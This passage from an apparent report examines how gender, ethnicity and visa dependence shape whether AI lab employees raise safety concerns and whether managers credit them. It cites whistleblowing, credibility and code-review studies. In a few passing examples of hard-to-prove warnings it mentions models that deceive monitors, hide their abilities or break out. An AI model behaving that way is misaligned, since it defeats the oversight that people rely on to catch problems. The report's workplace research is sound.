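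For *Strength in Numbers*, Karpowitz, Preece and Stoddard (2020) randomly assigned students on a selective accounting course to semester-long teams of five, each with either one woman or three. In recorded group tasks, lone women participated slightly less in the discussion, and when they did speak, they gained less influence than other students.

The two findings are compatible. Farh and colleagues' result applies to teams with supportive leaders, while the accounting teams had no appointed leader. Farh and colleagues also compared lone women with men on all-male teams rather than with their male teammates. A lone woman could speak as much as men on all-male teams but less than the men on her own team.

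In a second experiment, described in the 2023 paper, Karpowitz, O'Connell and colleagues tested whether being outnumbered reduces men's influence as much as women's. They assigned students on a general course to teams of six with either two women and four men or the reverse. After a group task, 7% of the outnumbered women were voted their team's most influential member, compared with 29% of the outnumbered men. Both women and men gave outnumbered women less than an equal share of votes.

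Halfway through the semester, the researchers gave each team a randomly chosen leader with mainly administrative duties. Votes for women rose close to parity in teams with a female leader, even where men were in the majority, but did not change significantly in teams with a male leader. About half the votes for women as most influential went to women other than the leader, so other women benefited too.

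These votes measure standing rather than speech, but they affect *r*, because a woman whose teammates seldom follow her suggestions has less reason to make another. The participants were American undergraduates, and colleagues who work together for years may come to judge one another more accurately. On the accounting course, the gap in monthly ratings of influence closed within four months, but votes after specific tasks showed no such improvement. Karpowitz and colleagues accept that the improvement in ratings may be an anomaly.

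If leaders make this much difference, a company-wide average of how much women speak up may not mean much. At the same lab, a woman on one team might speak as freely as any man, while an equally able woman on another team has stopped trying to raise concerns.

### Reporting wrongdoing

Reporting wrongdoing is rarer and usually riskier than commenting in a meeting, so a gender difference in one may not appear in the other. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviews 217 studies of what affects people's intention to blow the whistle. It lists twelve studies of gender, and women were more likely to report in five and men in seven.

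A split of seven to five is close to what chance would produce, since twelve coin tosses split at least that unevenly more than three-quarters of the time. The count also doesn't reflect the size of each study or of the difference it found. No study in the list found women and men equally willing to speak up. It seems unlikely that only 12 of the 217 recorded their participants' gender, so the list may have missed some that looked for a difference and found none.

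Women and men may differ in ways that depend on the circumstances. Of the five studies favouring women, one found the difference especially when people could report anonymously, and another especially when nobody had broken a law. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, likewise concludes that gender differences in reporting corruption depend heavily on context. It finds that women prioritise confidentiality and protection from retaliation when deciding whether to report, and that the reactions of friends, family and peers influence them particularly strongly.

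Both circumstances are relevant to labs, since a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law, and a confidential channel might bring in more concerns from women than from men. But this is a guess based on a few studies of other kinds of wrongdoing.

Most of this research also concerns what people say they would do. In 54% of the studies that Nicholls and colleagues reviewed, participants read about imaginary wrongdoing and said whether they would report it. Participants gave general views on whistleblowing in another 32% and answered questions about past events in only 14%.

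Studies that ask people whether they would report wrongdoing make personal traits look more important than they are. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples covering 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the situation and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to the intention to report than to actual reporting.

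One reason is that participants judging an imaginary case know exactly what happened and aren't risking their jobs, so their answers mostly reflect what kind of people they are, or would like to be. In a real case, the evidence may be unclear and the wrongdoer may decide their pay, and these circumstances can outweigh differences in character.

The weakening is easy to calculate if a trait affects action only by way of intention:

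```
correlation(trait, action) =
    correlation(trait, intention) × correlation(intention, action)
```

If the trait has a correlation of 0.3 with what people say they would do, and what they say has a correlation of 0.3 with what they do, multiplying the two gives a correlation of 0.09 between the trait and what people do. The trait would then account for 9% of the variation in what people say they would do, but less than 1% of the variation in what they do. A clear gender gap in questionnaire answers could almost disappear in practice.

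In a scenario, everyone also sees the same problem. At a lab, women and men may report at different rates because they differ in *h*, the probability of holding a concern, even if they are equally willing to speak up.

### Are women likelier to blow the whistle?

Research has not shown that either women or men are more likely to blow the whistle. The popular idea that women are natural whistleblowers comes partly from famous cases. In 2002, *Time* named three women its Persons of the Year for exposing failures at their organisations: Cynthia Cooper of WorldCom, Coleen Rowley of the FBI and Sherron Watkins of Enron.

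Famous cases are poor evidence because they leave out everyone who saw something and kept quiet. Even a complete list of whistleblowers would not be enough. If a quarter of a lab's staff were women, and women made up a third of those who reported a certain kind of problem, women on the staff would be 1.5 times as likely as men to report it. But if half of the people who had seen the problem were women, a woman who saw it would be half as likely to report it as a man who saw it.

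A better test is to ask people who have seen wrongdoing what they did next, as surveys of US federal employees have done. A lab using this test would ask staff about concerns they had but never raised.

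## Ethnicity, nationality and immigration status in speaking up

"Minority status" covers at least three things that could keep an employee quiet. Colleagues may treat the person as lower in status, the person may have learned different norms about challenging superiors, or the person may depend on the employer for the right to stay in the country. These often occur together, but not always. A Black American engineer in San Francisco may be treated as lower in status but doesn't need a visa, while a white Canadian colleague needs a visa but isn't treated that way. An engineer who moved from Seoul as an adult and later became a US citizen may still find it rude to contradict a boss.

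Ethnicity, nationality and immigration status each affect a different part of the decision to speak up. A person raises a concern if *p × r × B* is greater than *q × L + e*. People whose colleagues take them less seriously can expect less action on their concerns (a lower *r*). People who learned not to contradict superiors find speaking up more awkward (a higher *e*), or never consider it. People on visas have more to lose if they are fired (a higher *L*).

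The table below starts with the example of the engineer who had to be more than 50% sure that a test was broken and changes one term at a time. The numbers are illustrative.

| Engineer's situation | Certainty needed to speak | Certainty needed if reprisals were impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50% | 17% |
| Expects less action (*r* falls from 0.3 to 0.2) | 75% | 25% |
| Finds speaking more awkward (*e* rises from 5 to 15) | 83% | 50% |
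| Has more to lose (*L* rises from 100 to 200) | 83% | 17% |

The last two engineers are equally quiet, one because of fear of reprisals and the other because speaking up feels awkward. A channel that ruled out reprisals would make the visa holder as likely to speak up as the original engineer, but the engineer who finds it awkward would still be much less likely to. A manager could help that engineer more by asking directly what worries them. Neither measure would help much if managers ignore what some people say, in which case the managers have to change.

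There is far less research on how ethnicity, nationality and immigration status affect speaking up than on gender, where researchers have randomly assigned women to teams and recorded who spoke. Most studies of ethnicity use questionnaires and interviews. Haak-Saheem (2024), in *Expatriate voice*, notes that relatively few studies have examined speaking up among people working abroad.

### Being treated as lower in status

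Members of ethnic minorities seem less comfortable than others discussing some subjects at work. In *Racial discrimination within United Nations offices in Geneva*, an online survey of UN staff, 34% of respondents who identified with an ethnic, racial or national minority felt comfortable discussing racial discrimination at work, compared with 59% of those who did not. Women and men differed by only five percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

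But people may speak despite their discomfort. HR Dive describes a 2021 report by Wharton, Moody's and DiversityInc in which employees of colour agreed more strongly than white employees that they speak up against bias, and Black employees agreed most strongly. The two results are compatible because people who encounter more bias have more to report, so they can speak about it more often than their colleagues and still keep more of it to themselves. Neither survey is about technical problems, which have no obvious connection with an employee's ethnicity.

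An employer's past behaviour may also affect who speaks up. Bauer College's *Bauer Research Explores Link Between Broken Work-Related Promises & Ethnic Minority Employees’ Silence* (2018) describes several studies by Dejun Kong on broken promises to staff at US companies. Ethnic minority employees tended to see the broken promise as discrimination, and kept quiet for fear of retaliation or negative labels. If this holds at a lab, going back on a promised promotion could make an ethnic minority employee less likely to warn the lab about its models, even if the decision had nothing to do with ethnicity.

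Like fear, self-interest as a motive for silence varies with how people feel treated. *The silent minority* surveyed 502 working adults three times, at one-week intervals. People who saw a better diversity climate, roughly an employer that values people of different backgrounds, later reported less staying silent for their own advantage. The link was stronger among racial and ethnic minorities. People who think their employer treats them unfairly may see no reason to help it. However, the study did not randomly assign anyone to a better climate, so something else about these workplaces may explain the link.

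National Health Service staff in England can take concerns to colleagues called Freedom to Speak Up Guardians. In the most encouraging result, the National Guardian's Office found that Black and minority ethnic workers who did so had experiences comparable to those of white workers. This finding excludes workers who stayed away because they expected a bad reception. *Navigating silence and voice*, which is based on interviews with South Asian women working in the health service, reports that some avoided raising concerns because they feared isolation or damage to their reputation. The interviewees also talked about norms they had learned growing up, so the same person may have more than one of the reasons for silence in the table.

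None of these studies measures how often employees of different ethnicities raise the same kind of concern, which is what an estimate of *s* would require.

### Norms about challenging the boss

Power distance is the extent to which less powerful people accept that power is unequally distributed. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Voice and Power Distance* summarises a study by Botero and Van Dyne (2009) of employees in the United States and Colombia. Employees who accepted large differences in power spoke up less, while those who had a good relationship with their supervisor spoke up more. Managers can improve that relationship, though they have little influence over the attitudes to power that employees grew up with.

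People from such cultures may also protest less when nobody listens to them. In three studies, Brockner and colleagues (2001) found that having little say in decisions reduced people's commitment to their organisation more in the United States and Germany than in China, Mexico and Hong Kong. So fewer complaints from a lab's Chinese staff about its reporting channels would not show that the channels work well for them.

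The listener's background matters as well as the speaker's. In two studies, Ng, Van Dyne and Ang (2019, *Speaking out and speaking up in multicultural settings*) found that people spoke up less to a superior from a more distant culture, but only if they scored low on cultural intelligence, the ability to work effectively with people from other cultures. These people seem to have held back because they expected speaking up to achieve less (a lower *r* in the table). This suggests that practice in working with colleagues from unfamiliar cultures could help.

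The best-known research on Asian employees in the United States is by Jackson Lu, Richard Nisbett and Michael Morris, who published nine studies with 11,030 participants in 2020. Somers, in *A cultural clue to why East Asians are kept from US C-suites*, reports that large US companies had 2.82 South Asian chief executives per million South Asians in the country, compared with 1.92 per million for white people and 0.59 for East Asians. The researchers tested three explanations:

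- Prejudice seemed unlikely to be the main one, because non-Asian Americans showed more of it towards South Asians than towards East Asians.
- Motivation didn't differ. East Asian employees were as motivated at work as South Asian ones, and East Asian business students wanted leadership roles as much as their classmates did.
- Assertiveness did differ. East Asians scored lower than both other groups, and this statistically accounted for part of the gap in leadership.

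These studies measure who becomes a leader, so they are only indirect evidence about safety concerns. But the assertiveness scale included statements such as "I speak up and share my views when it is appropriate", which comes close to measuring voice. Some ratings came from other people, who could have been influenced by a stereotype of East Asians as quiet.

Differences by birthplace complicate the cultural explanation. *A study on why foreign-born East Asians but not US-born East Asians* (Cao and Zhang, 2024) reanalysed data from Lu and colleagues on MBA students who had nominated classmates as leaders. Among foreign-born students, East Asians received about half as many nominations as white students of the same age, background and personality. Among US-born students, East Asians received slightly more than white students, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

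Cao and Zhang conclude that growing up in an East Asian culture, rather than having East Asian ancestry, produces the gap. Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. A few popular students received many of the nominations, which their model doesn't handle well, and a simple comparison of foreign-born and US-born East Asians was only borderline significant. In one of the original surveys of large companies, 12.8% of foreign-born and 23.0% of US-born East Asians held senior positions, compared with 29.3% of foreign-born and 33.3% of US-born South Asians, so US-born East Asians were still well behind. Birthplace can also reflect differences other than culture, such as accent or visa status.

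Assertiveness doesn't explain the whole gap either, since Cao and Zhang's model already compares equally assertive students. A later paper, *A Social Network Perspective on the Bamboo Ceiling* (Lu, 2022), attributes part of the gap to friendships, because East Asians socialised more within their own ethnic group. If AI researchers share safety concerns about a model mostly with friends of the same background, many people may know of a problem before anyone tells a manager from outside the group.

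Critics also question whether quietness comes from culture. *Living between stereotype and erasure*, an interview study in medical education, argues that institutions can penalise assertive Asian staff for defying an expectation of compliance and then attribute the result to cultural fit. If so, some Asian employees are quiet because they have learned that assertiveness is penalised. Their low assertiveness would then be a consequence of status, and training them to speak up more would expose them to the penalty.

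Whatever the cause, the groups overlap heavily. In *Sino-India difference in collectivism and its association with cultural heritage concerning argumentation*, Indian participants scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on assertiveness than Chinese participants, so a randomly chosen Indian participant would be more assertive than a randomly chosen Chinese one about 59% of the time. A manager who assumed that a Chinese engineer would keep quiet and an Indian engineer would speak up would often be wrong. If results for Indian employees don't hold for Chinese employees, there is little reason to expect either group's results to hold for Black or Hispanic employees.

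### Visas that depend on a job

A US work visa typically ties the holder to a specific employer and job. Hunt explains that holders may face barriers to changing employer and must leave the country if they are out of work, which has raised concerns that firms have too much power over them.

*Does U.S. Immigration Policy Facilitate Financial Misconduct?* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a study of accountants, is the closest to the situation at a lab. It examines the effect of a sudden cut in the annual cap on H-1B visas in 2004, from 195,000 to 65,000. Companies that had relied on these visas for accounting jobs became 2.3 percentage points less likely to have an accounting irregularity after the cut. The drop in irregularities was larger where visa holders had more influence on financial reports or fewer other job opportunities. Evidence from visa lotteries, which allocate visas at random,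 supported the result.

Dai and colleagues argue that bosses found it easier to pressure people who could lose their right to stay, and had less reason to fear that those people would blow the whistle. They do not think the visa holders were dishonest. But they didn't observe anyone keeping quiet, so they can't distinguish silence about misconduct from reluctant participation in it.

Ron Hira, a political scientist, told TechTarget's *Employer power over H-1B workers could create financial risk* that the argument was unpersuasive. The researchers had employers' preliminary applications but did not know how many visa holders each company employed, and they treated a company that applied for one accountant the same as one that applied for 200. Nemit Shroff, a co-author, conceded the limits of the data but replied that they add noise rather than bias, and that a manager who wants to falsify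 revenue needs only one compliant employee. This reply is reasonable for fraud, but safety concerns can work the other way, because if five people see a flaw in a model, it may be enough for one of them to speak up. Visa dependence would then do the most harm when a visa holder is the only person who knows about the flaw.

More direct evidence on complaints comes from a very different group of workers. *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (Grittner and Johnson, 2020) examines complaints to the US workplace safety regulator as counties joined Secure Communities, a programme that raised the risk of deportation by sharing arrested people's fingerprints with immigration authorities. Counties joined at different times between 2008 and 2013, which made it possible to compare complaints before and after a county joined, between counties that had and had not yet joined, and between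 industries with many and few Hispanic workers.

Grittner and Johnson estimate that the programme cut complaints by at least 18% at workplaces where all the workers were Hispanic, relative to those where none were. Injuries rose by between 16% and 30% by the same comparison, apparently because employers who expected fewer complaints spent less on safety. Both effects disappeared at unionised workplaces. They attribute this to unions letting workers complain anonymously, which fits the prediction in the table that visa holders will speak up as readily as anyone else once reprisals are impossible.

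Many of the affected workers were in agriculture, construction or manufacturing, and some had no legal status. They were also complaining to the government, which is more daunting for someone who fears deportation than telling a manager. A machine learning engineer with a valid visa is much safer, so the 18% figure shouldn't be applied to a lab.

Skilled visa holders are also less tied to their employers than some critics suggest. The Cato Institute counts 1,115,069 moves by H-1B workers to new employers between fiscal years 2005 and 2024. But most people who change jobs can keep the old one until the new one is ready, whereas a worker fired for raising a concern can't choose when to leave. The law forbids employers to fire workers for raising safety concerns, but the U.S. Department of Labor warns that immigration status may limit the remedies available to workers who are fired anyway.

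Holders of several kinds of US visa can currently stay for up to 60 days after losing a job. On 11 September 2026, the US government proposed ending this grace period, arguing that a worker's status should depend directly on the job that justified it. According to *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas* (de Guzman, 2026), some workers would immediately become subject to deportation. Opponents include business groups and advocates for workers. In *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Shen, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asks the government to withdraw the proposal. The Economic Policy Institute wants to double the period to 120 days, arguing that without it workers could not safely leave an employer who breaks the law. The public had submitted more than 31,000 comments by the November deadline,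 according to *H-1B grace period plan draws 31,000 comments* (IANS, 2026).

### Foreign-born staff at a lab

Most theories about minority employees assume that they are few, but at an AI lab, most of a technical team may be foreign-born. A Chinese researcher whose teammates are mostly Chinese is unlikely to feel like an outsider among them. However, concerns have to reach leaders, who may have different backgrounds from the team. *Presumed Competent* cites reports on leading Silicon Valley firms in which white men and women were about twice as likely as Asian men and women to become executives. An engineer could therefore speak freely within the team and still hesitate to write to a vice-president.

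Learned norms may also matter less than the cross-national studies imply. Many foreign-born researchers did their doctorates in the United States or Britain, where arguing with senior people is part of the training. People who move abroad and join a lab may also not be typical of their home countries.

Visa dependence probably varies most within a lab. A well-known researcher who loses a job may have several offers within days, including one from an employer who can sponsor their visa, while a junior evaluator or someone in operations may need months to find one. If being fired is a loss of 120 on the table's scale for the researcher, they will speak once they are 57% sure, but an evaluator facing a loss of 250 will not speak even if they are certain. Consistent with this, Dai and colleagues found that the effect was stronger where visa holders had fewer other opportunities. Junior staff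 often run the tests, so the people with the most to lose may also be the first to see that something is wrong.

Even "visa holder" is a broad category. *Asian Indian Engineers on H-1B Visas in the United States* (Varma, 2020) found that working conditions differed significantly among Indian engineers on the same visa, depending on how they had entered the American technology sector.

A lab could partly separate the effect of visa dependence from that of ethnicity and culture by following the same employees before and after they receive permanent residence. Permanent residence largely removes the threat of losing their right to stay in the country, but their background stays the same. If they then raise a larger share of their concerns, and colleagues who were citizens throughout do not, visa dependence was probably part of the reason they had held back.

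The proposal to end the grace period also covers the O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability, so it would weaken the advantage that sought-after researchers have. A job offer that arrives a week after dismissal is less useful to someone who already has to leave the country. A cautious employee might line up another job before raising a concern, and by then the lab may have released the model.

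## How managers respond: credit, action and retaliation

A manager who hears a safety concern may credit the employee for raising it, act on it or punish them for it, and these responses do not always go together. A manager might pass a warning to executives and still give the engineer who raised it a poor review. Credit and action roughly correspond to *c* and *u* in the formula for a concern's path to leadership. Most of the harm from retaliation comes later, because employees who experience or witness it are less likely to raise the next concern.

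Research on other workplaces suggests that supervisors give ethnic minority employees less credit for speaking up. It also suggests that people act on women's reports less often than on men's, though mainly when no other evidence confirms the report. Rank also seems to protect men from retaliation better than it protects women.

### Credit for speaking up

In *Who Gets Credit for Input*, Howell, Harrison and colleagues (2015) studied 693 employees in 89 credit union units. Among employees who reported speaking up equally often, supervisors gave more credit to members of the ethnic majority, full-time staff and people at the centre of the workplace's informal networks. Some lower-status groups spoke up more than their colleagues, but this did not make up for the credit they lost.

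The lost credit affected careers, since employees whose supervisors noticed them speaking up received better performance evaluations a year later. Howell and colleagues describe this as an implicit pathway for discrimination. At a lab, the effect could build up over time. If a manager remembers most of one engineer's warnings and few of another's, the first may be promoted, and colleagues may then take that engineer's next warning more seriously because of the new title.

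Ethnicity could also affect credit by shaping who socialises with whom. If a lab's Chinese researchers mostly socialise with one another, as East Asian business students did in Lu's research, a manager from outside the group might overlook them both because of their ethnicity and because they have weaker social ties to the manager.

This study is better evidence about careers than about what leaders learn, because a supervisor who forgets who pointed out a faulty cash machine may still have it repaired. The study also relied on employees' own reports of speaking up, so if some groups counted passing remarks that others left out, part of the gap in credit would reflect differences in what people said rather than who said it.

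Peers, as well as managers, give credit. McClean, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Consequences of Voice*, found that men who proposed improvements gained the most status and were the most likely to emerge as leaders, ahead of women who made proposals and men who warned of problems. A man who proposes a better monitor may therefore gain standing that a woman with the same design would not. But most safety concerns are warnings, and men seem to gain less from those.

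Colleagues can help through amplification, which means publicly endorsing someone's idea and crediting them for it. Bain, Kreps and colleagues tested this in three studies with more than 2,760 participants in the United States. Amplification made the original contribution seem better and raised the speaker's standing, whether the speaker was a man or a woman. It also made the amplifier look good, so colleagues have a selfish reason to do it.

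A colleague might amplify a concern by saying in a release meeting that Mei's point about the missing tests needs an answer before launch. This requires someone who understood the point, agrees with it and will say so in front of the boss, and there may be no such colleague when the warning is unpopular and launch is a week away. Amplification can also mislead a manager, who may not know whether the colleague has new evidence from rerunning the test or is speaking up only out of loyalty.

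### Reports that nobody else can confirm

The most detailed evidence on whether people act on a report comes from research on abuse at work, such as shouting, sabotage and spreading rumours. *Reject or Protect* combines a survey of US federal employees with five experiments. Its main subject is corroboration, meaning evidence that supports a report without relying on the word of the person making it.

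Of the 14,515 employees in the 2016 survey, 6,879 had experienced or seen abuse. The analysis covers the 2,469 who reported it and answered the other relevant questions. After adjustment for ethnicity, age, length of service and type of abuse, employers took corrective action in 23% of the cases women reported and 27% of those men reported. The correlation between gender and action implies a slightly larger gap before adjustment, roughly 28% for women and 34% for men.

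Women's lower rank doesn't seem to explain the gap, which shrank somewhat but remained statistically significant after the researchers also adjusted for pay, supervisory status and permission to work from home. The gap also didn't vary detectably with whether the abuser was the employee's supervisor.

The researchers considered whether women might be more likely than men to see any response as inadequate. Among people who had not reported the abuse, women and men were about equally likely to say that the employer had acted anyway, which counts against this explanation. However, the difference between this result and the one for people who did report was not quite statistically significant.

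Women and men may also report different cases, which is harder to rule out. Women reported 57% of the time and men 50%, which would offset part of the gap in how often employers acted. But if women reported more often because they included milder incidents, employers might reasonably have acted on a smaller share of their reports. The survey recorded the type of abuse but could not fully measure its severity.

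Ethnic minority employees were about as likely as white employees to see action on their reports. The estimate is precise enough to make a disadvantage of more than two or three percentage points unlikely. In the credit unions, by contrast, ethnicity affected who got credit for speaking up. Employers may act on a report without thinking any better of the person who made it, or the two kinds of workplace may differ. The survey compared white employees with everyone else, so it could have missed a disadvantage for Black employees if Asian employees did better than average.

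In the experiments, everyone judged the same report, so differences in their responses could not come from some cases being milder. In the first experiment, 493 people recruited online heard a recording in which a participant in an earlier study complained that a teammate had made offensive remarks. The researchers used an AI voice generator to make two versions, one from "Michael" and one from "Sabrina", with identical words, speed and emphasis. Some listeners then learned that a third teammate had confirmed the story, and others learned that this teammate had not replied. The listeners rated the case's priority from 1 to 5, knowing that a higher rating made sanctions against the accused more likely.

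Without the teammate's confirmation, Sabrina's report received an average priority rating of 3.49 and Michael's received 3.76. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of Michael's report would be higher than one of Sabrina's about 59% of the time. The difference disappeared when the teammate confirmed the story.

Three more experiments used other kinds of evidence:

| Evidence that could confirm the report | Woman, unconfirmed | Man, unconfirmed | Woman, confirmed | Man, confirmed |
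|---|---|---|---|---|
| A witness | 3.49 | 3.76 | 4.25 | 4.12 |
| A saved chat log | 3.23 | 3.48 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| Several colleagues | 2.57 | 2.90 | 3.51 | 3.45 |
| A video recording | 2.48 | 2.94 | 3.70 | 3.57 |

The first two rows show how much priority participants themselves gave the case. The last two show how seriously they expected other people to take it, which is weaker evidence of what anyone would do. The gender gap was statistically significant for unconfirmed reports in all four experiments, but not for confirmed reports in any of them. Women were slightly ahead on confirmed reports in all four, so they may have a small advantage there.

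The researchers explain the pattern with aversive discrimination theory, which holds that people who sincerely believe in equal treatment still fall back on stereotypes when the facts are unclear, because nothing in the situation shows them that they are being unfair. In the video experiment, participants also rated how believable the person was, and the woman's lower credibility accounted for much of the gap in expected action when there was no video.

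*Reject or Protect* counts escalating a case to someone with more authority as corrective action, and the priority ratings work in much the same way. The ratings therefore measure something like *c* × *u*, because a participant who gave a low priority may have doubted the report, or may have believed it but thought it unimportant.

A good track record raised a report's rating about as much as a witness did. In another experiment, 499 participants heard the female voice. When nobody had been able to check her earlier reports, participants rated an unconfirmed report 3.17 and a confirmed one 3.95. When they learned that two of her earlier reports had proved accurate, they rated her unconfirmed report 3.95 too. The experiment had no male voice, so it does not show whether a track record closes the gap between women and men.

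### Why corroboration works, and when it might not

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows how corroboration can shrink a gap without making anyone less biased. In terms of odds:

```
odds that the report is right =
    odds before hearing it × weight of the person's word × weight of other evidence
```

Suppose a manager thinks there is a one in ten chance that a test is broken, or odds of 1 to 9. An engineer then reports that it is broken. The manager multiplies those odds by 4 if the engineer is a man and by 2 if the engineer is a woman. With no other evidence, the manager now thinks there is a 31% chance that the test is broken if a man reported it and an 18% chance if a woman did. If the manager investigates anything above 25%, they will investigate only the man's report.

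If a log also supports the engineer's account, with a weight of 50, the probabilities rise to 96% and 92%. The manager then investigates either way, despite still giving the woman's word half as much weight.

The result changes if the warning sounds far-fetched. If the manager starts with odds of 1 to 999 that a model is deliberately hiding its abilities, the same statement and log raise the probability to 17% when the man gives the warning and 9% when the woman does. The log widens the gap, which was only 0.2 percentage points after the statement alone. A manager who investigates anything above 10% would follow up on the man's warning but not the woman's.

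The participants in *Reject or Protect* judged events that most people find easy to believe, like a teammate being rude. Asking for evidence might therefore help a lab treat people equally when they report ordinary problems, but not when they report strange ones. For those, the lab would need either much stronger evidence or managers who took the warnings seriously before anyone had proved them.

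### From abuse to safety warnings

There is good reason to expect the gap to appear at labs. Many safety concerns are predictions, and a researcher who thinks the next model will learn to deceive its monitors has no witness or recording. By the time the evidence is conclusive, the harm may have happened. *Reject or Protect* suggests that corroboration may also affect how people respond to safety concerns, but does not test this.

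Other concerns are much easier to check than a complaint of abuse. The researchers found in a pilot study that 70% of workplace abuse reports relied only on someone's verbal account. An engineer who says that a colleague removed a failed test from a release report, however, can often point to a file history. Executives could partly check the concern that the two OpenAI employees wrote to them about. They could find out how closely the company monitored its models during testing, but nobody could have shown in advance that the models would break out.

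If corroboration matters at labs, it could especially help women who raise concerns about bias. Women more often name bias as their main worry about AI, and a team can test for it by giving a model the same prompt with different names. Someone who worries about losing control of future models usually has less evidence. A female researcher with a well-documented bias problem may be taken more seriously than a male colleague with a speculative warning, even by a manager who trusts women's word less.

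But the numbers for accusations of abuse are hard to apply to technical warnings. *Reject or Protect* attributes women's low credibility partly to myths about women and abuse, such as the belief that women exaggerate minor misdeeds. A manager could believe this and still trust a female engineer's analysis of a test, or could reject it but assume that women are weaker at security. Acting on an accusation also risks punishing an innocent person, which checking a test usually does not.

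The participants also did not know the person whose report they judged. A manager at a lab may already know whether an engineer's warnings tend to be right, unless the engineer is new, but executives may never have met the person. On the other hand, the participants lost nothing by giving a case a higher priority, whereas a manager who takes a warning seriously may have to delay a release. A manager who does not want to delay has a motive to find the report unconvincing and can use a stereotype as an excuse.

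The need for corroboration also creates a problem for anonymous channels. Some employees will speak only anonymously, and an anonymous report hides the writer's gender and ethnicity. But *Reject or Protect* warns that people may ignore anonymous reports because they tend to have little corroboration. An anonymous writer also loses the benefit of a good track record. An anonymous channel could therefore raise *s*, the share of concerns that people voice, while lowering *c*, the share that managers credit. Anonymous employees who attach logs or instructions for reproducing the problem would lose much less credibility.

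### Judgements of technical work

Code review is a closer comparison to technical warnings. At most software companies, a colleague must approve an engineer's changes before they go into the shared code. The reviewer judges a technical claim from a named person, much as a manager does when an engineer says a test is broken.

Google has studied what it calls pushback in code review. *Using research to make code review more equitable* (Murphy-Hill, 2022) defines pushback as the perception of unnecessary interpersonal conflict while a reviewer is blocking a change. *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review* (Murphy-Hill and Cheng, 2022) found that its frequency varied with the code author's gender, ethnicity and age. ZDNet's *Google looks to reduce pushback bias in developers software code review* reports that women had 21% higher odds of facing pushback than men.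 Compared with white engineers, the odds were 54% higher for Black engineers, 42% higher for Asian engineers and 15% higher for Latino engineers.

These are differences in odds, so they can sound larger than they are. If 2% of men's changes met with pushback, odds 21% higher would mean about 2.4% of women's changes. Still, Murphy-Hill and Cheng estimate that the excess pushback takes up more than 1,000 engineer hours a day at Google. The result for Asian engineers is particularly relevant to AI labs, where they may be the largest group on a technical team, because a group's size does not guarantee its members an easier reception.

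The Google researchers adjusted for seniority and length of service, but they were comparing different pieces of code. A recent experiment on the effect of rank avoided this problem by showing everyone the same code. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four short pieces of code, each randomly labelled as the work of either a Level 1 engineer, the most junior grade, or a principal engineer.

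The engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, harder to read and less secure when the label was "Level 1". They also rated its author as less competent. The combined ratings differed by 0.15 for the code and 0.18 for the author, in units of the standard deviation of a single rating. The effect did not differ detectably between junior and senior reviewers, so it does not look like senior engineers favouring other senior engineers.

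The label had no detectable effect on how many comments reviewers left or on whether they would recommend the author for a job. Evidently, people can think less of someone's work without treating it differently, at least in an experiment. A manager might similarly doubt a junior evaluator's warning in private and still check it.

Butler and colleagues kept the author's gender ambiguous, so their experiment isn't direct evidence about women. But it suggests that if women and ethnic minorities at a lab are more often junior, reviewers who are biased only about rank will still discount their work more on average. In the Google data, senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of high pushback than junior ones. Butler and colleagues estimate very roughly that bias in how reviewers judge identical code could account for a third of that difference.

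Evidence on gender from open-source software is less consistent. Terrell and colleagues, as summarised by Butler and colleagues, found that project maintainers on the code-sharing site GitHub accepted women's contributions more often than men's when they could not see the contributor's gender, and less often when they could. One would expect this pattern if women wrote better code on average but faced bias.

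*Code Reviews in Open Source Projects* (2022) extended the comparison to 14 datasets. Men had a significantly better chance of acceptance in seven of them, and women in six. Women whose profiles did not reveal their gender did better in three projects and worse across all four groups of GitHub projects, which contradicts the earlier result. These results show no general tendency for reviewers to reject women's work more often. They vary so much between datasets that a project's culture probably matters more than anything the projects have in common, and the same may be true of teams within a lab.

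Women at Google also have fewer chances to show their judgement in code review. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues found that women there did about 25% fewer code reviews than men, partly because people tended to choose men to review their code. A software tool that recommended reviewers amplified the difference. A track record can substitute for corroboration, so people whose colleagues rarely ask for their opinion may find it harder to get an unproven warning accepted.

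Google has also tried having developers review code without seeing who wrote it. Murphy-Hill describes a trial with 300 developers in which the speed and quality of the reviews stayed about the same. A lab could similarly give the technical case in a written safety concern to a reviewer who doesn't know who made it. In a small team, though, the reviewer may be able to guess. Some reviewers may also need to ask the author questions, which is difficult if the author must stay anonymous.

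### Retaliation and rank

Rehg, Miceli and colleagues surveyed the military and civilian employees of a large US base for *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* (2008). According to INFORMS, the journal's publisher, 3,288 of about 9,900 employees responded, and 37% of respondents had seen wrongdoing in the previous year. Women who reported wrongdoing perceived more retaliation than men who did.

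Most of the retaliation was less drastic than dismissal. Among people who experienced it, 15% mentioned a poor performance appraisal, 14% closer scrutiny of their daily work, 12% verbal harassment or intimidation, and 10% colleagues or managers withholding information needed for the job. Some of this would be hard to prove, and managers may not see it as retaliation.

Different circumstances predicted retaliation for women and men, though both faced more of it when colleagues didn't support them. Men with little power also faced more retaliation than powerful men, but power made no significant difference for women. Women faced more retaliation when the wrongdoing was serious or affected them directly. If this holds at labs, the women who raise the most serious concerns about a model face the greatest risk of retaliation.

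Retaliation damaged both women's and men's relationships with their supervisors, but it was associated with deciding to blow the whistle again outside the organisation only among women. Leaders who punish a woman for an internal report may therefore next hear about the problem from a regulator or a journalist.

Rehg and colleagues studied only one base, and they measured retaliation as employees perceived it. A poor appraisal after a complaint may be revenge or may reflect poor work, and the employee cannot always tell which. About two-thirds of the staff did not respond, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

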